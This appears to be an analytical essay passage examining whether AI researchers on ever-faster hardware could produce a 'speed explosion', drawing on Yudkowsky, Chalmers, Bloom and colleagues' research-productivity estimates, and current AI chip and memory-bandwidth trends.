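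In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used similar reasoning to challenge his critics. He argued that any regular curve of rising difficulty that prevented an explosion would also wrongly imply slower-than-exponential progress by human engineers. The integral test supports him if research effort was constant, because a regular research function that avoids the infinity can grow barely faster than linearly. But effort was not constant, as Kitchen had pointed out in 1996, and Yudkowsky himself noted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours into successive generations of chips.

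### What a stall would cost

A research function need not be smooth. In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagined that chips would stop improving in 2020 and that engineers would need ten years to find the next breakthrough. For researchers running on the chips, the function would be flat for ten subjective years. Their speed would stay constant during the stall, so it would last ten calendar years divided by that speed. The stall would take about 57 days at 64 times human speed and less than four days at 1,024 times human speed.

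The same stall at the beginning would add ten calendar years, because the researchers would still be thinking at human speed. Early obstacles therefore delay the date much more than later ones of the same size. Even a stall of ten researcher-years after every doubling would add only 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 calendar years, so speed would become infinite after 12.9 years instead of 2.9.

The stalls would have to keep getting longer to prevent infinite speed in finite time. If they lasted 10, 20, 40 and then 80 subjective years, each would take five calendar years, and an infinite series of them would never end. A physical process that took a fixed amount of calendar time after every doubling would have the same effect. A single permanent stall would also be enough, and Yudkowsky accepted that a process with flat or bounded output could remain stuck for a billion years.

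### What does a singularity in a model mean?

Some theorists treat a prediction of infinite knowledge as a reason to reject a model. Sandberg describes work by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who consider a model of knowledge plausible only if it never predicts infinite knowledge in finite time. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, this condition rules out every power above 1. The futurist Ray Kurzweil also thought a power above 1 was hard to justify in theory, and saw the unlikelihood of infinite information as a tentative reason to exclude it.

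Sandberg replies that a simplified model can be useful without holding forever. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which mark the limits of where the theories apply. An infinity in a growth model probably means that growth will change character, or that some factor missing from the model will become important as the date approaches. He thinks a model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on its behaviour at the singularity. He says few people, if any, consider literally infinite progress plausible. Yudkowsky agreed, writing in the 2008 essay that infinite computation in finite time would require physical laws of a different character.

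In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates. It had almost the same form as the continuous speed explosion, with population inversely proportional to the time remaining until Friday 13 November 2026, when it became infinite. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the equation implied a doubling time of about thirty years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

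World population was instead a little over 8 billion when the date arrived. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the equation's forecasts remained fairly accurate until about 1993, although Sandberg says population departed from the curve around 1970. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the model had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster probably wouldn't have been surprised, because according to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, he expected social, biological or ecological limits to keep the population within bounds.

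Von Foerster's equation went wrong long before its predictions became physically impossible. In 1993, it still implied a doubling time of about 17 years. The speed explosion equation could also fail well before computers approach a physical limit. It has less evidence behind it than von Foerster's did, because his curve matched centuries of accelerating growth, whereas computing has shown only steady doubling. The acceleration in the speed explosion equation comes entirely from replacing calendar time with subjective time.

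In 2013 Yudkowsky doubted that speed would follow this curve even roughly before reaching physical limits, but he still expected research to go substantially faster if researchers could speed up their own thinking. How much faster depends on how long the equation holds. If it holds for ten doublings, the researchers reach about a thousand times human speed in 2.9 years, while human engineers under Moore's law would need twenty years to make computers that much faster. If it holds for only two, the researchers become four times as fast in 2.2 years, compared with four years for human engineers to achieve the same improvement.

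## Does the argument need each machine to be smarter than the last?

The argument does not need smarter machines, because the researchers in Yudkowsky's series become faster but never smarter. They must, however, be clever enough from the start to design every computer in the series. The intelligence explosion, by contrast, needs each machine to be smarter than its designer. Chalmers's defence of it therefore depends on a claim about intelligence that the speed explosion does not need, although the speed explosion depends on a similar claim about time.

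### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues for an intelligence explosion in three steps. First, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, which he calls AI+. Soon after that, there will be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He calls the last step the amplification premise.

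To support it, he imagines a chain of machines. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its designer by some margin. That makes it better at designing machines too, so it can build a successor that beats it by at least the same margin. The successor can do the same, and so on. If the margin is 10% and AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough, since 1.1^49 is about 107.

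The chain depends on the proportionality thesis, which is the claim that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent machines rises at least in proportion. Chalmers needs this to hold only for one type of machine that the designers can keep building, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++.

The thesis implies nothing about how long each generation takes. To justify "soon after", meaning within decades, Chalmers adds a separate premise that the machines will run on much faster hardware than human brains. If each generation took two years, as it might at human speed, 49 of them would take 98 years. The intelligence explosion therefore depends on speed to happen within decades, while the speed explosion doesn't require any rise in intelligence.

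### Three ways the thesis could fail

Intelligence may have a ceiling. Hutter imagines a world containing only games of tic-tac-toe. Perfect play is easy to learn and can't be improved on, so computing speed could explode in this world without intelligence increasing. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computing, so players can still improve. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to an upper limit. Hutter also doubts that humans are near one, but says he cannot rule it out.

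Each generation's gain in intelligence may be smaller than the last. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence relative to the starting level is then the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which levels off at about 1.21. The first four generations produce a gain of 19.9%, and all the later ones together add less than two percentage points.

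McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements like this one reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument excludes such a series by definition, because each machine in the chain must beat its designer by at least a fixed margin. This makes the argument valid but leaves open whether designers can always build a machine that meets the definition.

Finally, intelligence may not correlate well with design ability. Chalmers cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing as evidence that it does. He argues that the difference between Turing and an average human seems relatively small, but led to the difference between "a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. He adds that the example comes from the beginning of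 computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns would hold up over many generations of machines.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parallel argument with the same weak point. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, producing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts this, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the brain's capacity limits how far teaching can go. Supporters of the intelligence explosion have to explain why designing machines is different. Chalmers regarded the proportionality thesis as the key issue, and in 2012 he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on it.

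In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that a one-unit rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. On these figures, the feedback is currently too weak for an explosion, but it may become strong enough.

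### Why constant quality avoids these problems

Chalmers does not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence, so the speed explosion avoids all three failures. The series requires no gains in intelligence, so neither a ceiling on intelligence nor diminishing gains would stop it. Correlation is not a problem either, because a good chip designer running at twice the speed is still a good chip designer.

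The speed explosion argument also doesn't require a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the same programs have improved exponentially. Hutter shows that a change of scale can even produce an infinity. If perfect chess counts as an intelligence of 1 and a program's intelligence I rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − I) becomes infinite when the program reaches perfect play, although its play has not changed abruptly.

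Speed has a natural unit. A researcher who does ten days' thinking in one calendar day has a speed of ten, whatever anyone believes about intelligence. One of Thorstad's objections to the intelligence explosion therefore doesn't affect the speed explosion. He notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million-fold, and that it is implausible to call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. Intelligence therefore seems to grow much more slowly than hardware. But the speed explosion is about hardware and doesn't require intelligence to grow as fast. Thorstad's other objections, including rising research difficulty, bottlenecks and physical limits, still apply.

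This measure of speed works best while the researchers remain the same programs. If they changed their own software as well as their chips, Hutter's doubts about the boundary between speed and intelligence would apply, and it might be hard to tell how much of the improvement was speed.

### The argument's own proportionality claim

Yudkowsky's series assumes that doubling the researchers' speed halves the calendar time to the next doubling. This is also a proportionality claim, and part of it is true by definition, because a mind running twice as fast has twice as much subjective time in each calendar year. The other part is the empirical assumption that the next doubling will take no more subjective time than the last one did.

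Researchers at eight times human speed, for example, have eight subjective years in every calendar year. If the next doubling takes two subjective years, they finish it in three calendar months. If it takes sixteen, they need two calendar years, the same time a doubling took when they ran at human speed. Their speed therefore doesn't guarantee what they will achieve in those eight subjective years.

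The argument can hold without exact halving. Economists who study AI research use a number r, the returns to research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) describes r as the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1, stays steady when r is exactly 1 and slows when r is below 1. The borderline case, r = 1, corresponds to the linear research function in the earlier integral test.

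The same number can describe research on computing speed. If r is constant, each doubling of speed takes 2^(1/r) times as much subjective time as the one before. The researchers are also twice as fast, so the calendar time changes by a factor of 2^(1/r)/2. If the first doubling takes two years and the researchers change machines after each doubling, the results are as follows:

| Returns to research (r) | Calendar time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time to infinite speed |
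|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119% | never |
| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 89% | 18 years |
| 1.9 | 72% | 7.1 years |
| Yudkowsky's premise (constant subjective time) | 50% | 4 years |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of r for three areas of AI research, of which 1.2 is the lowest and 1.9 the highest. These estimates are for software, and r may be different for research on chips. The table shows that Yudkowsky's premise is much stronger than he needed for an infinity, though not for an infinity in four years.

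The empirical half has better historical evidence than Chalmers's single example of Turing. Thorstad's transistor figures amount to 25 doublings in 50 years, and each generation of engineers was presumably no more intelligent than the last, so many doublings have not required smarter designers. However, these were doublings of transistor numbers rather than speed, and the engineers became more numerous and better equipped over that time. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here, since success at one stage of a technology does not show that the same minds can continue it indefinitely.

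### What a faster researcher could never design

Chalmers gives a formal version of his argument that avoids the word "intelligence". For any measurable ability G, he defines G′ as the highest level of G in any system that a given designer can create. G is self-amplifying if designers can create systems with more of it than they have, and if each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. When G is intelligence, the second condition is the proportionality thesis.

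These definitions include no time limit. If G is computing speed, G′ is the speed of the fastest computer that a researcher could ever create, whether that takes a week or a million years. Running the same researcher twice as fast produces that computer sooner but doesn't make it any faster. Speed is therefore not self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense when the quality of the researchers stays constant.

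Adding a deadline restores the feedback. Suppose the researchers have two calendar years and stay on their current machines throughout. At human speed, they have time for one doubling, from speed 1 to speed 2. At twice human speed, they have time for two doublings, from speed 2 to speed 8. Doubling the researchers' speed has quadrupled the speed they can reach by the deadline.

Even with a deadline, the feedback works only until the researchers reach their design ceiling, the limit of what minds like theirs can invent. Suppose that human-quality researchers could never make computers more than about a thousand times faster than the first machines in the series, because the next step needed an idea that none of them would ever have. AI researchers would reach that limit after ten doublings, in slightly less than four years instead of the twenty that humans would take, and then make no further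 progress. Ord lists this among the ways an intelligence explosion could end, stalling far below any physical limit because of "limitations inherent in the starting AI".

Tadepalli offers a reason to take such ceilings seriously. Standard economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is the output they get from each unit of computing on those tasks. Neither can make up for a lack of the other. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can replace another, AI systems that could do only half the tasks would raise research capacity less than sixfold, even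 with unlimited computing, because people would still have to do the rest.

The speed explosion avoids this problem at the start because it begins with AI researchers who can do everything that human researchers can. The problem would return if developing a later generation of computers required work that neither humans nor human-equivalent AI could do. Nobody knows where that point lies, but it may be very far off because researchers can build on earlier results.

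In practice, AI researchers would probably not stay at one level of quality. Tadepalli estimates the returns from improving capability at 3.45 and from improving efficiency at 1.07, and both must exceed 1 for software alone to drive an explosion. The estimates are uncertain enough that either could be below 1, but efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. This suggests that AI systems are learning to do new kinds of research task faster than an explosion would require, while their efficiency is improving only just fast enough. Capability and efficiency don't correspond exactly to quality and speed, however, because Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency.

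### Combining the two explosions

In Chalmers's combined case, each generation takes two subjective years and is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. This case remains striking if speed has a limit but intelligence does not.

Suppose that speed stops rising after 20 doublings. The machines are then about a million times as fast as at the start, but only 6.7 times as intelligent. A hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, so 29 remain. Two subjective years now pass in about one minute, and the machines get through the remaining generations in about half an hour. The result for lower speed limits is:

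| Doublings before speed stops rising | Intelligence at that point (start = 1) | Calendar time for the remaining generations | Total time to a hundredfold gain in intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98 years | 98 years |
| 3 | 1.3 | 11.5 years | 15 years |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 | 2.6 | 28 days | 4.1 years |
| 20 | 6.7 | 29 minutes | 4 years |

Five doublings in speed reduce a century to less than seven years. After ten, more speed makes little difference to the total time, because the early generations take up nearly all of it.

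Speed explains why the last 29 generations take half an hour, but not why intelligence increases a hundredfold. The hundredfold gain depends on the proportionality thesis, which here assumes that each generation can make its successor 10% more intelligent, 49 times in a row. If the gains halved each time instead, intelligence would never exceed about 1.21 times its starting level, however many generations there were. The half hour also depends on each generation taking only two subjective years. If the subjective time doubled with each generation after the twentieth, starting from two years, the remaining 29 would take about a thousand calendar years.

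Ord proves that in any feedback loop that proceeds in separate steps, a quantity becomes infinite by a definite date only if the durations of the steps add up to a finite time and the gains add up without limit. Even extremely rapid gains are therefore not enough if the steps do not shorten fast enough, nor are shorter steps if the total gain levels off.

The gains can still be very small. Suppose each generation's gain is 10% divided by its generation number, which gives 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. These gains begin like Chalmers's diminishing series, but their total has no limit. Intelligence doubles after about 620 generations and rises a hundredfold after about 6 × 10^19. If speed kept doubling forever, all these generations would fit into four years. If speed stopped increasing after 20 doublings, intelligence would still reach twice its starting level about ten hours later, but the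 hundredfold gain would take more than 100 trillion years.

If returns diminish, Chalmers still expects a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, to produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. If each gain in intelligence is half the previous one, as in his example, then after 20 doublings of speed the researchers would be about 21% more intelligent than at the start and a million times as fast.

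## Would each doubling still take two years of researchers' time?

For about half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the number of people doing the work changed. Each doubling could therefore have taken more work than the last, even though the pace was steady. In 1996, Hanson asked for a defence of the constant doubling time. The best evidence comes from economists' later estimates of how much work went into Moore's law.

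### How much more work did each doubling take?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Yudkowsky's premise assumes that research productivity is constant for chips.

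For Moore's law, the economists took research output to be steady growth of 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is a doubling every two years. To measure the input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 chip-equipment makers worldwide. They divided the total by the average income of male American graduates to estimate how many skilled people the money could have hired. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also do other research, so the economists used patent records to estimate the share spent on semiconductors.

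By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips improved no faster at the end of the period than at the start, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. The period contained 21.5 doublings, and each took about 14% more effort than the one before. Kitchen was therefore right in 1996 that a growing workforce had produced only a steady doubling.

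The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If the records leave out firms that later disappeared, early effort was larger than it seems and the true rise was smaller. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, since Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. But chip-makers also used ideas from other fields, such as materials science, and they did not count the research that produced those ideas. That omission matters for the speed explosion because AI researchers who worked only on chips could not rely on other fields to speed up with them.

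### Putting the rising effort into the model

Bloom and colleagues describe diminishing returns with an exponent, β. Research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology, so a higher β means the work gets harder more quickly. When growth is steady, β equals the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, β is about 0.07/0.35, or 0.2, so research productivity halves with every five doublings.

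Suppose that the speed of AI researchers follows the same rule. Their progress per subjective year is then

(1/s) ds/dy = ks^(−β),

where s is their speed, y is subjective time and k is (ln 2)/2, or 0.347. Since they live through s subjective years per calendar year,

ds/dt = ks^(2−β).

Setting β to zero gives the continuous version of Yudkowsky's argument. Speed still becomes infinite for any β below 1, because the power of s is then above 1. This happens after 1/[k(1 − β)] years, or 2.9/(1 − β). A β of 0.2 delays it by about nine months, from 2.9 years to 3.6.

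The delay is short because the researchers gain speed much more quickly than the work gets harder. After five doublings, the next one takes twice as much subjective time as the first did, but the researchers are 32 times as fast. The table shows how long a doubling would take at the pace reached at each speed:

| Researchers' speed (human = 1) | Subjective time per doubling (β = 0.2) | Calendar time per doubling (β = 0.2) | Calendar time per doubling (β = 0) | Calendar time per doubling (β = 1) |
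|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 32 | 4 years | 6.5 weeks | 3.3 weeks | 2 years |
| 1,024 | 8 years | 2.9 days | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 1,048,576 | 32 years | 16 minutes | 1 minute | 2 years |

The researchers would need 43 years of their own time to become a thousand times as fast, compared with 20 under Yudkowsky's premise. Becoming a million times as fast would take them 216 years instead of 40, which is too long for one human career.

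Yudkowsky's premise is therefore false as a description of the historical record, although the argument still leads to an infinity when the premise is corrected. With constant effort and β = 0.2, the research function is (1 + 0.07y)^5, a fifth power instead of an exponential. Under this function, chips would have become about a thousand times as dense by 2014 if the workforce had stayed at its 1971 size. They actually became about three million times as dense, doubling every two years.

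Other ways of counting research effort change the date only moderately:

| Measure of research effort | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Implied β | Time to infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 3.3 years |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 3.6 years |
| Broad measure, with less weight on conglomerates and newer specialist firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 3.7 years |
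| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 4.7 years |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971 and grew into one of the largest. Even so, a β of 0.39 is far below 1.

The first doubling takes two years only if the AI researchers match the whole industry's current effort, which is much larger than its effort in 1971. If output is proportional to effort, a workforce that supplied half that effort would need four years for its first doubling and would reach infinite speed after 7.2 years. A workforce that supplied a tenth of it would reach infinite speed after 36 years. The series therefore starts on schedule only if an AI can match a human researcher and someone pays for enough copies.

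### When would the work get harder too quickly?

β exceeds 1 only if each doubling takes more than twice as much effort as the last. If that had been true since 1971, research effort would have had to grow more than three-million-fold to keep Moore's law steady, instead of the 18-fold it actually grew.

Such steeply diminishing returns are common elsewhere. In the 2017 working-paper version of their study, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the US economy, between 3.7 and 6.8 for wheat yields and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. If researchers' speed improved with a β as high as that for corn yields, it would never become infinite. Among the cases in which research productivity fell, chips have the lowest β, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. Bloom and colleagues attribute the faster fall to demand for better chips, which drew in researchers unusually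 quickly, so the easier ideas were used up sooner.

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge both the general conclusion of this work and the use of β. They matched US patents to census records covering all private American employers and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Growth in a firm's patents also predicted growth in its sales per worker at least as well in recent years as in earlier ones. They think something other than a shortage of ideas, such as regulation or changes in market structure, may be holding growth back.

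This evidence weakens the case that research has become harder across the economy more than the case that it has become harder for chips. Sales per worker can stagnate for many reasons unrelated to research, but transistor density measures the technology itself. Patent counts also cannot show whether the next doubling of density has become harder. Even if companies now file more patents per dollar, that doubling may still need 18 times as much money.

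Fort and colleagues make another objection, which does apply to chips, that economists can always make the equation match the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period. The figure of 0.2 therefore summarizes what happened to chips between 1971 and 2014, and nothing in the calculation explains why it should stay the same. Other causes might also have raised spending. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may do "defensive" research to protect their market position. If chip-makers did much of this, the technical work got harder more slowly than the spending suggests, and β is below 0.2.

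In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested that Intel might have adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law. If so, the trend could have stayed steady even when the work became easier or harder. He thought someone at Intel would have had to make such decisions, but he did not know how to check this from readily available data.

If β does rise above 1, the outcome depends heavily on when. If it were 1.5 from the beginning, AI researchers would be only about 20 times as fast after twenty years, whereas human engineers keeping up Moore's law with a growing workforce would have made computers about a thousand times faster. But suppose β stayed at 0.2 for the first ten doublings and then jumped to 1.5. By then the researchers would be doubling their speed every three days, and they would complete eleven more doublings in the following year before slowing to one every four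 months. Yudkowsky made this point without the numbers, arguing that a later increase in difficulty would still leave "a bonanza" from the improvements made before it.

A rise in β therefore threatens the argument most if it begins before AI researchers take over. Chip engineers already near the limits of their current technology would hand over a much harder problem than the one they faced between 1971 and 2014.

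### Is faster thinking equivalent to more research?

The 18-fold rise in effort came mostly from hiring more people and buying them more equipment. In the speed explosion, the same researchers would instead have more time. Extra people sometimes duplicate one another's work, so an 18-fold increase in spending may have produced less than an 18-fold increase in useful research. If so, the difficulty of the work has risen less than 18-fold.

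Bloom and colleagues' main estimate assumes no such duplication. They argue that their measure already gives less talented recruits less weight, because those recruits earn lower wages, and that duplication should matter less when a workforce grows gradually. As a check, they try an exponent of 0.75, which means doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68%. Research productivity in chips then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which lowers β to about 0.15. With that β, faster researchers, who would not duplicate their own work, would reach infinite speed after 3.4 years.

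Research also needs things other than thought, which weakens the argument. Bloom's measure counts money spent on laboratories, materials and computers as the number of people it could have hired. Faster thinking would increase only part of this input. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research.

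Let h be that share, so that doubling the researchers' speed multiplies the rate of progress by 2^h. The model becomes

ds/dt = ks^(1+h−β),

and the date of the infinity becomes 2.9/(h − β) years. With h = 0.6 and β = 0.2, that is 7.2 years, twice as long as before. The explosion would fail if thinking made up 20% or less of the inputs.

The result is the same whether the other 40% consists of laboratory equipment or computers, because faster thought is the only new source of acceleration in either case. Equipment stays as it was. Computers were already getting faster during the decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, and research productivity still fell. The formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment, which may not be true of a factory or an experiment that takes a fixed amount of time.

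The ratio h/β is a version of r, the returns to research effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines r as λ/β, where λ is the exponent on research effort, and attributes this definition to Bloom and colleagues. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. If all inputs count in full, a β of 0.2 gives an r of 5.

Data on graphics processors lead to almost the same result. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses an earlier estimate by Davidson that r was 5.2 for hardware between 2006 and 2022, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, which corresponds to a β between 0.14 and 0.23. The agreement is encouraging because the data cover a later period and a different measure of progress, price-performance. However, Solomonoff's model uses price-performance and Yudkowsky's does not.

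Davidson and colleagues lower r from 5 to 3 when they count only thinking. They then double it to 6, because better hardware also makes it possible to train more capable AI models, and lower it to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. The doubling depends on better models, so it belongs to an intelligence explosion rather than a speed explosion. Without it, the same proportional reduction would lower r from 3 to 2. If h is still 0.6, β is then 0.3 and speed becomes infinite after 9.6 years. After considering how close current chips may be to fundamental limits, Davidson and colleagues estimate a chance of very roughly 65% that AI-driven improvements in chip technology would accelerate on their own, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

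An r above 1 does not guarantee that the singularity would come soon. In *GATE*'s equation for hardware research, the exponent on research spending is only 0.14 and the exponent for diminishing returns is 0.077. Doubling the spending therefore speeds up progress by about 10%, while doubling the efficiency of hardware slows it by about 5%. The ratio of these exponents, r, is 1.8, so there is still a runaway. But if doubling the researchers' speed helped only as much as doubling their budget, and the first doubling took two years, infinite speed would be 46 years away. The four-year argument works only if extra thinking time speeds up progress far more than extra spending does.

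Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density, and a denser chip does not necessarily let a mind think proportionately faster. If the same 7% yearly growth in effort had made thinking speed grow by only 17% a year, the first doubling would take four years and β would be 0.4. The infinity would then be 9.6 years away, even if thinking is the only input. If speed had grown by less than 7% a year, β would be above 1 and there would be no infinity. The strength of the historical evidence therefore depends on which property of a chip limits how fast an AI researcher can think.

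### How fast are AI chips improving now?

The two-year starting point comes from transistor density, but AI researchers would run on AI chips. According to *Trends in AI*, which the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the performance per dollar of these chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The doubling time is considerably uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

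Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many calculations at half the precision does not count as an improvement. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation of chips from NVIDIA, the leading supplier. The estimate uses peak performance from specification sheets, but real programs may run much more slowly because of memory, networking or software.

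The performance of individual chips in 16-bit calculations, a common measure, has grown more slowly, by 36% a year, or a doubling every 2.3 years. Epoch AI notes that specialised circuits and number formats have brought further gains. Some of the improvement comes from buying more expensive chips. NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, but costs about 5.5 times as much.

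These trends fall on either side of Yudkowsky's two years, so they change the model's results only slightly. With β = 0.2, a first doubling time of 1.7 years puts infinite speed 3.1 years away, and 2.3 years puts it 4.1 years away. If thinking makes up only 60% of the inputs, the figures become 6.1 and 8.3 years. Uncertainty about how much research gains from faster thinking therefore matters more than uncertainty about the current pace of improvement.

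Recent progress may also depend on a growing workforce, just as Moore's law did. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, much faster than performance per dollar. Such sales growth gives chip-makers the money and the incentive to hire more researchers. Epoch AI's figures do not include the research effort behind the new chips, so we can't tell from them whether β is still near 0.2.

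## What would make an AI researcher think faster?

The four-year series assumes that doubling the speed of computers doubles the speed of the researchers who run on them. This seemed a safe assumption in 1996, because each new generation of processors ran existing programs faster than the last. Since then, computers have improved mainly by doing more calculations at once. This does little to speed up a chain of thought in which each step depends on the one before, though it makes running many such chains in parallel cheaper.

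### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor works in steps, and a clock sets their pace. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz (million steps per second) in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz in 2004. That is a 5,000-fold rise, or a doubling every 2.7 years. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 6,200 megahertz, only 1.6 times as fast, while the number of transistors on the largest chips had risen several hundredfold.

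The reason is heat. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor shrinks by 30%. Its area halves, C and V fall by 30%, and f can rise by about 40%. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many and run about 40% faster without getting hotter.

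By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. Transistors designed for very low voltages never switch off completely, and the current they leak grows exponentially as the switching threshold falls. If the voltage stays the same, shrinking a transistor and speeding it up leaves its power unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors produces twice the heat. Chip-makers therefore kept clock speeds roughly constant and used the extra transistors for more processing units. Better designs still let processors do more in each step, so single calculations continued to speed up, but much more slowly.

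If clock speed alone determined how fast an AI could think, there would be no speed explosion. In the model that allows for diminishing returns, speed becomes infinite only if it has been growing faster than research effort. Research effort in semiconductors rose by about 7% a year, while clock speeds grew by about 2.4% a year between 2004 and 2024.

Price-performance, total computing and serial speed once rose together but now rise at different rates. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* lists the specifications of two recent NVIDIA systems, each a rack of 72 AI chips. The newer one, the GB300, performs 50% more operations per second than the GB200 and holds 54% more data in its fast memory. But both read that memory at the same rate, 576 terabytes per second, and this rate largely determines how fast a single copy of a language model can think.

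### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. The model computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to compute the next. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call this process "inherently sequential". Reading a prompt is faster because all its tokens are already there, so the model can process them together.

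For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it learned in training) from memory. It does very little arithmetic with each weight before it needs the next, so the top speed for one user is roughly the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second can write at most about 57 tokens per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to a model with 8 billion weights on a phone and gets about 19 tokens per second.

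Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed would not make an AI researcher think faster, because the limit is how quickly the chip can read data from memory. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), by Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA, models a chip that can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs only about 42 operations per byte even when it serves 32 users at once, so more than 90% of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

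Leitl (1996) was therefore right to name memory bandwidth as the bottleneck in his objection to Yudkowsky, though bandwidth has since risen a good deal. According to Ma and Patterson, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. These increases imply doubling times of 1.6 and 2.4 years. If thinking speed followed bandwidth, and research effort grew by 7% a year as before, speed would become infinite after 4.7 years instead of 3.6. The price per unit of bandwidth in the stacked memory that AI chips use also rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025.

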